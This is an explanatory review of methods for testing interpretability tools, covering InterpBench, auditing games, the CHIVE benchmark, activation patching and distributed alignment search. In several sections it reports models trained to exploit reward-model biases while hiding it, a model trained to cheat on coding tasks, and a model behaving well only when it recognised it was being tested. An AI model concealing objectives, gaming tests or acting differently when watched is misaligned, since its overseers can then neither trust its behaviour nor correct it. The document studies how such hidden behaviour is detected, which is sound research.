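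$$f(x;\; c \leftarrow c(x')) = A(x;\; s \leftarrow s(x'))$$

Suppose the algorithm looks up a drink's country and then that country's capital. If a tester runs the network on "champagne" but replaces the value of its country component with the value from a run on "sake", the network should output "Tokyo".

This condition ignores components that have no assigned step. Gupta describes a tiny network that satisfies it perfectly, although changing a single unassigned unit flips the output. In the networks they trained this way, many unassigned components also had large effects. A tool that reported such a component would be right about the network, but the answer key would count it as an error. InterpBench therefore adds a condition for every unassigned component $u$:

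$$f(x;\; u \leftarrow u(x')) = f(x)$$

Copying values from another run into the unassigned components must leave the output unchanged. With this condition, the effects of these components fell to almost zero.

The team used the benchmark's 16 main models to compare methods that search for the connections responsible for a computation. ACDC was the most accurate, while subnetwork probing needed the most computation and did poorly. These methods look for mechanisms rather than content, but the same models could test a tool that reads content, because the researcher knows which component should hold each intermediate value.

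The approach has not carried over to large models. Gupta now calls the work elegant but useless, because getting it to work even on Tracr's small algorithms took a long time, and the number of interventions grows exponentially in a naive implementation. That judgment seems too harsh, since the approach can catch errors in a method before anyone uses the method on a real model. But a small network running a simple algorithm represents little that a lens or an NLA could describe in words.

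### Models trained to hide something

Model organisms provide a less complete answer key, because the researchers know what they trained the model to hide but not where or in what form the model stores it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used model organisms. They first trained a language model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The biases ranged from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them while concealing that it was doing so.

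In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, would reveal this objective. They used neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that touch on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. At the start of each response, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the middle and later layers. Both words appeared consistently in all three groups, most often on the prompts that touched on a bias. Neither appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model with the objective.

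This is good evidence because the baseline model rules out the possibility that "reward" appears in every assistant's activations at that point. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. The lists were mostly ordinary words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", so an auditor who didn't know the secret might have missed those two.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten. When they made the response begin with "I", these words were common in the cheating model and essentially absent from a baseline. They were already common in an earlier version that had been trained on documents describing the cheats but had not yet had any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A hit can therefore reflect what a model has read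 about a behaviour as well as a tendency to engage in it.

### Auditing agents

In an auditing game, an investigator who hasn't been told what is wrong with a model organism has to work it out using a given set of tools. The investigator is now usually an AI agent, which makes it practical to repeat the game many times with different tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the reward-model secret. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original auditing study. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice that the model puts chocolate in recipes.

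According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found a description that attributed the behaviour to known reward-model biases. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a bias they had already seen to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

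SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier version of the game, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study, and failed with one trained without them. An SAE trained on the planted documents may work as a complicated search engine for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both tools on generic text only. The NLA still contained some information about the secret, because it started as a copy of the audited model.

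Results also depended on the layer and on the auditor's other tools. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but never mentioned reward models in general. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, it found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Adding the later training data to the search made the auditor do worse, because it expected the problem to come from that data and mostly searched there. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor's strategy.

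The earlier grading rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit such evidence. They adjusted the automated grader until it agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports, then left it unchanged for all runs. The new clause was a reasonable correction, but it means the win rates can't be compared with those from the earlier game.

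Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens in a different auditing test, using six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model was representing. An agent judged each claim using one tool, and a grader gave up to ten points for the answer and the evidence. The agent with the J-lens did about as well as the one with an NLA on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0, while the agent with the NLA scored 10.0 and 9.9.

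That test is biased towards the NLA because the answer key came from NLA results, so the result is better evidence that the two tools often agree than that either is correct. For example, one transcript showed Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to an English message about drinking vodka late at night. According to the key, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed nothing Russian at those positions, so the agent answered no and lost points. The NLA's answer has some independent support, since the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". But that doesn't show when the representation first appeared, so either tool could be wrong about the early positions.

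### Why planted answers may be easy to find

Training a model on one narrow secret tends to leave content in its activations that is unrelated to the prompt. For example, "reward" can appear in the activations while the model answers "What is 17 times 23?" *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple strategy that uses this. For a model trained to keep a secret word, an investigator can read the concepts active where the assistant's turn begins and flag any that appear nowhere in the conversation. Similar strategies work on the reward-model organism.

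Most natural behaviour offers no such clue, because its cause is usually in the prompt. If a model secretly trained to think about France shows "France" on a question about tax, the word stands out. On the champagne prompt, everyone expects "France" to appear, and they want to know whether it affects the answer.

How easy a secret is to find also depends on how the researchers planted it. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that results on model organisms vary significantly with the training method. A tool that finds a secret in one organism should therefore also be tested on organisms that learned the same secret in other ways. Even those tests would not show whether the tool can explain behaviour that nobody planted.

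### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test tools on natural behaviour and released it in August 2026. Nobody knows the true cause of most natural behaviour, so CHIVE tests whether a tool helps someone predict how the model would behave if the prompt were slightly different.

One example involves a short function that Gemma-3-27B had to explain:

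`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were called `a` and `b` instead of `max` and `min`, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were evidently a major cause.

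CHIVE finds and investigates such cases automatically:

1. The model under study answers several thousand prompts, 30 times each. Most are real user conversations from a public collection called WildChat.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
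3. An Opus 4.6 agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses for each. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the yes/no question to every response.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

The explanations can be wrong, so CHIVE doesn't use them as the answer key. It turns each edit into a claim that this change to the prompt would shift the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. CHIVE leaves out edits in between to reduce labelling errors from sampling noise. The difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of at most 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never appear to shift the rate by 50.

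The false claims are plausible, since each one comes from an idea that the investigating agent chose to test. A model describes each edit without access to its effect, so the wording can't reveal the answer. Further filters remove vague causes, results that don't reproduce and edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained. Dropping the filters did not change the conclusions. The whole process cost about $1.90 per investigation in Opus fees, so it is affordable to repeat on another model.

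A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the transcript and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also call a tool up to five times. An activation oracle answers a question about a chosen part of the transcript. An NLA describes the activations at up to 32 token positions per call, and an SAE lists the 15 most active features and their labels at each of up to 32 positions. The predictors cannot edit the prompt or the activations, because that would let them run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result.

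None of the tools improved the predictions. These are the AUROC scores on Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The SAE and the NLA made Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly worse. Qwen3-8B and a reasoning model gave the same overall result as Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and token positions, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but none of this helped. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so a poor choice of tokens is unlikely to explain the result.

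### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were towards "the edit has no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, Gemma's output described `*&a5`, in code recovered from a compiled program, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was only a side effect of the recovery. From the transcript alone, the predictor attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions mentioned "preventing optimisation" at every token of Gemma's explanation and did not mention the surrounding code. With these descriptions, the predictor correctly attributed the mistake to a memorised association with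 `*&a5` itself.

In another case, Gemma called a Twitch tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although the transcript alone had pointed it towards the right answer.

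The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but almost never described one as causing the other. NLA descriptions included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but combining these hints with the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

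Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. An activation may contain both "parameter names" and "wrong range" without any record that one led to the other. A tool would then have to examine the model's weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain the link, but current tools can't extract it. Better instructions could also help, although the attempts so far did not. CHIVE can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it did not test lenses or linear probes.

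People often defend these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, which can then be tested by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included hints. Even so, anyone who credits a tool with a discovery should first check whether a model can guess the same thing from the behaviour alone.

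The same data can also train models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. On investigations left out of training, two Qwen models trained this way came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. These results don't support the idea that models have special access to themselves, although Li, Guo and colleagues found evidence of it in a narrower test with the same two models. Such an advantage may take more training data to appear when the behaviours are so varied. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline to produce more data on Qwen3.6-27B.

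### Does the test favour reading the transcript?

Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE project, responded to the results in the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study. Marks considers CHIVE a fair test, had thought the tools might help, and became less confident in their usefulness and reliability when they did not. But Marks argues that the test's design favours behavioural methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Every answer in the key comes from editing a prompt, so every behaviour in the test depends on something visible in the prompt.

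Marks expects the tools to be most useful where such experiments are difficult. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it detects that it is being tested. Checking this by experiment would require a convincing scenario in which the model could kill someone. A model might also give an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice, even though its activations represent those flaws.

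This fairly describes what CHIVE leaves out, but it isn't evidence that the tools work in those cases. The tools are attractive there because no reliable answer exists to compare with, which also makes their readings hard to validate. The post's main text takes a similar view. The behaviours in CHIVE are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviours might have clearer representations, but the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes is not encouraging for harder ones.

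The post also discusses system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Anthropic's system cards use these tools to make statements about what a model represented, for example that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE doesn't test such statements. But this one reassures readers only because it implies that the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had thought this was wrong. CHIVE gives reason to doubt such implications when they rest on a tool's output alone, and *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* recommends treating them as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. It also recommends stating which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool, a comparison that most system card case studies lack.

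### Proxy tasks and how they fail

Predicting the effect of an edit is a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a goal that researchers can't measure directly. The prediction isn't useful in itself, since anyone who can run the model can just try the edit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the field should judge its progress by such tasks. By its criterion, a proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince you that you were closer to the real goal.

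Their argument draws on the team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team mostly measured how well an SAE could reconstruct activations with few features, and found better designs by that measure. But nobody could say what a given reduction in reconstruction error meant for understanding a model. The team learned far more from testing concrete predictions. For example, they predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. Nanda and colleagues also advise trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only if those fail. CHIVE's transcript-only predictor is a simple baseline of this kind.

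Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports this approach but sees a serious weakness in it. The more researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal (Goodhart's law). Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly checking proxies for flaws and changing them when they stop tracking the goal, but Amer objects that they don't fully explain how to tell when that has happened.

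When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. After researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The drop to zero was surprising enough to raise suspicion, but researchers might have mistaken a gradual decline for progress.

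*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects more broadly that pursuing a metric crowds out understanding. It cites NLAs as a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the describer can invent content. These are real weaknesses, but they don't show that researchers would do better without proxy tasks. The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs suggests that, without such tasks, researchers can spend a long time on a method and not learn whether it works.

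Using several proxies with different weaknesses makes drift easier to notice. In the auditing game, NLAs appear to help explain why a model misbehaves, but in CHIVE they don't. This disagreement shows that a good score on planted secrets can't replace a test on natural behaviour, though it doesn't show which test is closer to the real goal.

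## Testing whether the model uses what the tool reads

CHIVE and the auditing games test whether a tool's output helps an investigator, not whether the model uses the representation that the tool reads. If a probe finds a direction for France in the activations of the champagne prompt, a researcher has to change the activations along that direction and see how this affects the model's answer, "Paris". There are several ways to do this, and each can give a convincing result for the wrong reason.

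### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the country from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove each activation's component along the probe's direction, as in the J-lens ablations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, because other directions may also encode the country. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
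4. Let the model finish its computation from the edited activations, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

If "Paris" is still the top answer, the model probably doesn't depend on a linear encoding of the country at that layer and position. It may still use a nonlinear encoding, or later attention layers may copy the country from unedited tokens. Other components can also compensate for the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier evidence that normally inactive backup components become active when researchers ablate the usual one.

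If the answer changes, the erasure may just have damaged the model. Removing the same number of random directions controls for this. The erasure may also have removed something correlated with the country. If every prompt about France in the probe's training set mentions wine, erasing the country also erases wine.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on the property the probe detected. Removing a property can leave the predictions unchanged even if the property was easy to decode.

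### Patching one run into another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run instead of deleting part of it. Take the champagne prompt as the clean run and the same prompt with "sake" as the corrupted run. The score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but copies in one activation from the clean run, and the score rises to 2. The normalized patching effect is

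$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean score. The effects of different activations don't have to add up to 1, because two of them may carry the same information.

This patch shows that the activation is sufficient to restore most of the preference for "Paris". Patching in the other direction tests whether it is also necessary. If copying the sake activation into the champagne run lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5, an eighth of the full difference, the model probably also represents the country elsewhere.

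Users can also check a patching tool on a case with a known answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, if the two prompts have the same length and each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input. A normalized effect other than 1 in this case points to a bug.

### Swapping a named variable

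An ordinary patch shows that an activation affects the output, but not what information it contains. In the example above, the patched activation could contain the country or the finished answer. An interchange intervention distinguishes these possibilities because each would lead to a different output.

The researcher first writes down a small causal model of the task, such as drink → country → capital, then patches an activation from one prompt (the source) into another (the base). Suppose the source is "The currency of the country that makes sake is" and the base is the champagne prompt. The patched network should output "Tokyo" if the activation holds the country, or "yen" if it holds the source's answer. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the causal model's.

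*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an arithmetic example. The base prompt is "17+25=", which requires carrying a 1, and the source prompt is "30+47=", which doesn't. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. An answer of 77 would mean the patch had transferred the whole sum.

A single activation usually holds several things, so researchers often want to swap only part of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part. It starts with a few random directions at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix $P$. For each pair it computes

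$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

which gives the activation the source's values along those directions and leaves the rest as it was. The model then finishes its run, and training adjusts $P$ to make the causal model's predicted output more likely. The final test uses new pairs.

### What MIB found

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on two tracks. The first tests methods that find a circuit, the set of components and connections that perform a task. The second tests methods that find where a model represents a named variable. The four main tasks are identifying who received something in a sentence with two names, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The second track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are Llama-3.1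 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small, and a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

On the circuit track, researchers keep the connections a method chose, replace everything else with activations from another prompt, and check how closely the behaviour matches the full model's. They do this for circuits of many sizes and average the mismatch, so 0 is best. Random circuits scored around 0.7. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored between 0.00 and 0.22 on the language models. Patching each connection directly was not always better. On the two-name task, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is so slow that they had to use too few examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

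On the variable track, DAS did best overall. The table shows average accuracy across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right choice, Gemma | Country of a city, Gemma | Carried 1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 57 (67) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons | 56 (76) | 50 (64) | 52 (64) |
| Selected SAE features | 48 (57) | 48 (56) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 49 (57) | 35 (46) |

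"Neurons" here are the individual numbers in an activation. On almost every variable, SAE features did no better than neurons, even though the same procedure selected both. This fits the earlier evidence that SAEs offer little when someone has already named the concept. The result for DAS is less surprising, because only DAS used the causal model to construct its directions.

The carried 1 was hard for every method, and results on Gemma were at chance. The low scores could mean that the model doesn't compute a carry at all, or that it represents one in a form these methods can't isolate.

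MIB uses only questions that the model answers correctly before the patch. Its scores therefore measure how well a method locates a variable when the model answers correctly, and may not apply when the model makes mistakes.

### Activations the model never produces

An edit can push an activation far outside its normal range, and the model's output may then show little about how it processes ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues give this as a reason to patch in values from a real run instead of adding noise or setting components to a constant.

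But swapping only part of an activation may create a vector that the model never produces on its own, because it combines parts of two real activations. Researchers can check for this by comparing the edited activations with ordinary ones, particularly along the directions that later layers read.

These tests also need random edits of the same size for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson had used the number of flipped replies as evidence that a harmfulness direction controls refusal, with 23% of replies flipping in Llama-3.1-8B. A follow-up on 100 prompts compared that direction with 20 random ones of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the most disruptive random directions flipped 61% of borderline replies at the smaller strength and 83% at the larger. Only the harmfulness direction consistently shifted the model's preference towards the safe side, but a count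 of flipped replies would have ranked the disruptive random directions above it.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues found a less obvious problem, in which a swap has exactly the predicted effect but works through a pathway that the model normally leaves inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

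$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what a successful swap should produce, although the third unit never changed. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected first unit, and the swap transferred part of it to the dormant second unit.

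The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. If a text mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". It does this using information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP was unimportant for the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

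| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

These comparisons are the controls. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP activation had slightly the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so they removed the part that the three most relevant attention heads don't read.)

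MLP layers are especially prone to this illusion. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix reduces the MLP's 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. The matter is hard to settle because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, describing the toy network's hidden layer with rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. They also consider whether an MLP might really contain two representations whose effects cancel, but find this implausible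 because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on what seems likely in a network, not on a measurement. The experiment establishes only that the learned direction's effect is not one that the MLP has on the task in normal operation.

### When a part does more than the whole

Even the faithful direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this larger effect doesn't imply that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

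Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the activation. To a first approximation, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta),$$

and patching the whole activation has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$. Take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole patch gives 1, and so does swapping along $\Delta$ itself. But the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ gives 1.207. It leaves out the remaining direction, whose effect is −0.207. If instead $w = (0, 1)$, the whole patch does nothing, while the halfway direction gives 0.5. That is the dormant pathway again.

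Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a stronger effect, so it tends to select directions with exaggerated effects. On a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, making it match the effect of replacing the input, and this removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Inside the network, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at most sites, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

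A researcher who reports the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, and should not treat a larger effect from the learned direction as stronger evidence that the model uses it. This objection is weaker against DAS's lead in MIB, because many of MIB's pairs require the answer to stay the same. For the city questions, half of the cases test whether changing one attribute leaves the others unchanged, and an exaggerated effect wouldn't help with those.

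### Outcomes with no room to move

Patching also fails when the outcome is already at its limit. Reblitz-Richardson changed how harmful a request appeared by patching activations. The patch shifted refusal consistently in OLMo-3, but in Llama-3.1-8B it sometimes raised refusal and sometimes lowered it, which looked like a bug.

The same patch did consistently change Llama's moral judgement of the request, so the patch worked. But Llama again refused nearly all of these requests without the patch, which left little room for refusals to increase. Researchers can check that a patch works by measuring a second outcome that it should change. They can leave room for the original outcome to change by choosing prompts for which it occurs about half the time.

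A patch can also come too late to have an effect. At layer 16, adding harmful content affected Llama's refusals much more than removing it did, and OLMo showed no such pattern. But removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, so the outcome was apparently settled by layer 16, rather than Llama's refusals being hard to reverse. When Reblitz-Richardson compared both models at layer 12, the difference on the asymmetry measure shrank from 1.03 to 0.26, and Llama's own asymmetry was no longer distinguishable from zero. Similarly, replacing France with Japan after the model has retrieved "Paris" may do nothing, even if the model used France to retrieve it. Patching at a range of layers shows where patches stop having an effect.

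### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only select flat subspaces, but a model might encode a variable in a more complicated way. One extension is to pass the activation through a flexible, reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers and convert back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on this function, the test becomes meaningless because, under fairly weak assumptions, it can match any algorithm to any network.

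If different inputs produce different activations, and the activations can lead to every possible output, a sufficiently flexible function can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activation, assigns whatever value the algorithm calls for, and after the swap selects an activation that produces the required answer. The function can therefore carry out the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

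Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the two-name task with language models that had random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the complexity of the function provides information that accuracy alone does not.

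The first control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. The second is to choose the type of function allowed in advance and compare several levels of complexity, as with probes. The theorem does not apply if the search is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm has to include an assumption about how the network encodes the variable.

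### Decodable but hard to correct

If a model holds the right answer internally but gives the wrong one, reading the internal answer should in principle help someone fix the mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage. Doctors had judged 144 of the 400 patient messages hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of those, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

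The researchers then tried four kinds of edit. A correction turns a missed hazard into a detected one, and a disruption does the reverse.

| Edit | Corrections | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting medical concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at a layer chosen with the logit lens, high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
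| Steering at the best probe layer, high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting random concepts in Steerling produced 26 corrections and 29 disruptions, so the first result is not evidence that the hazard concepts mattered. The last two methods used the average difference between activations for detected and missed hazards. At low strength, the steering version did no better than a random direction. At medium strength, it produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the highest strength. These counts cover only hazardous messages, so a direction that made the model flag more messages of every kind would also look good.

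Basu and colleagues suggest that the SAE edits had no effect because later layers compensated for them. But code that failed to apply the edits would give the same result, and the random-feature control can't rule this out because it also changed nothing. An edit large enough to force a change in the output would have served as a positive control. The SAE was also weak, since it was trained only on the 400 messages and had about 1,455 features active per token, which is far from sparse.

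The headline finding is a 53-point gap between what the model represents internally and what it does. The gap is an AUROC minus the share of hazards detected, and the two are on different scales. Part of the gap also comes from the program that scored the replies, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%.

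The probe's score is also weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it looks. It was already 0.96 at the first layer, so much of it may come from vocabulary. The source of the messages may also have raised it. Doctors wrote half of the messages, and 66% of those were hazardous, compared with 6% of the other half, which came from real patients. A classifier given only the source of each message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's direction may therefore reflect writing style as much as danger, and changing the style would be unlikely to correct the model's advice.

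The study shows that a near-perfect probe doesn't guarantee a useful edit, but it doesn't establish that Qwen knew about the hazards and failed to act on them. Even if the decoded information is medical, later layers may read it from another direction, or the model may never use it for this decision. Someone who only needs to catch the errors may not need an edit. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a person, which requires that the information be decodable but not that the model use it.

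### What a causal claim needs in order to generalise

A patch that works on fifty prompts may fail on the next fifty. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this often happens because the experiment answered a different question from the one in the conclusion. They sort questions with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as the example:

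- Association: do certain activations predict refusal? A probe can answer this.
- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Patching and steering can answer this for the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse?

Evidence from one step doesn't support a claim at a higher one. For example, showing that a set of components can change refusal doesn't show that the model needs them to refuse, or that they are the only components that can change refusal.

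The third step is easier to reach for a neural network than for a patient or an economy, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with a different activation and observe the result. It is harder to generalize from the edits and prompts that have been tested to ones that haven't, which requires assumptions about which parts of the mechanism stay the same.

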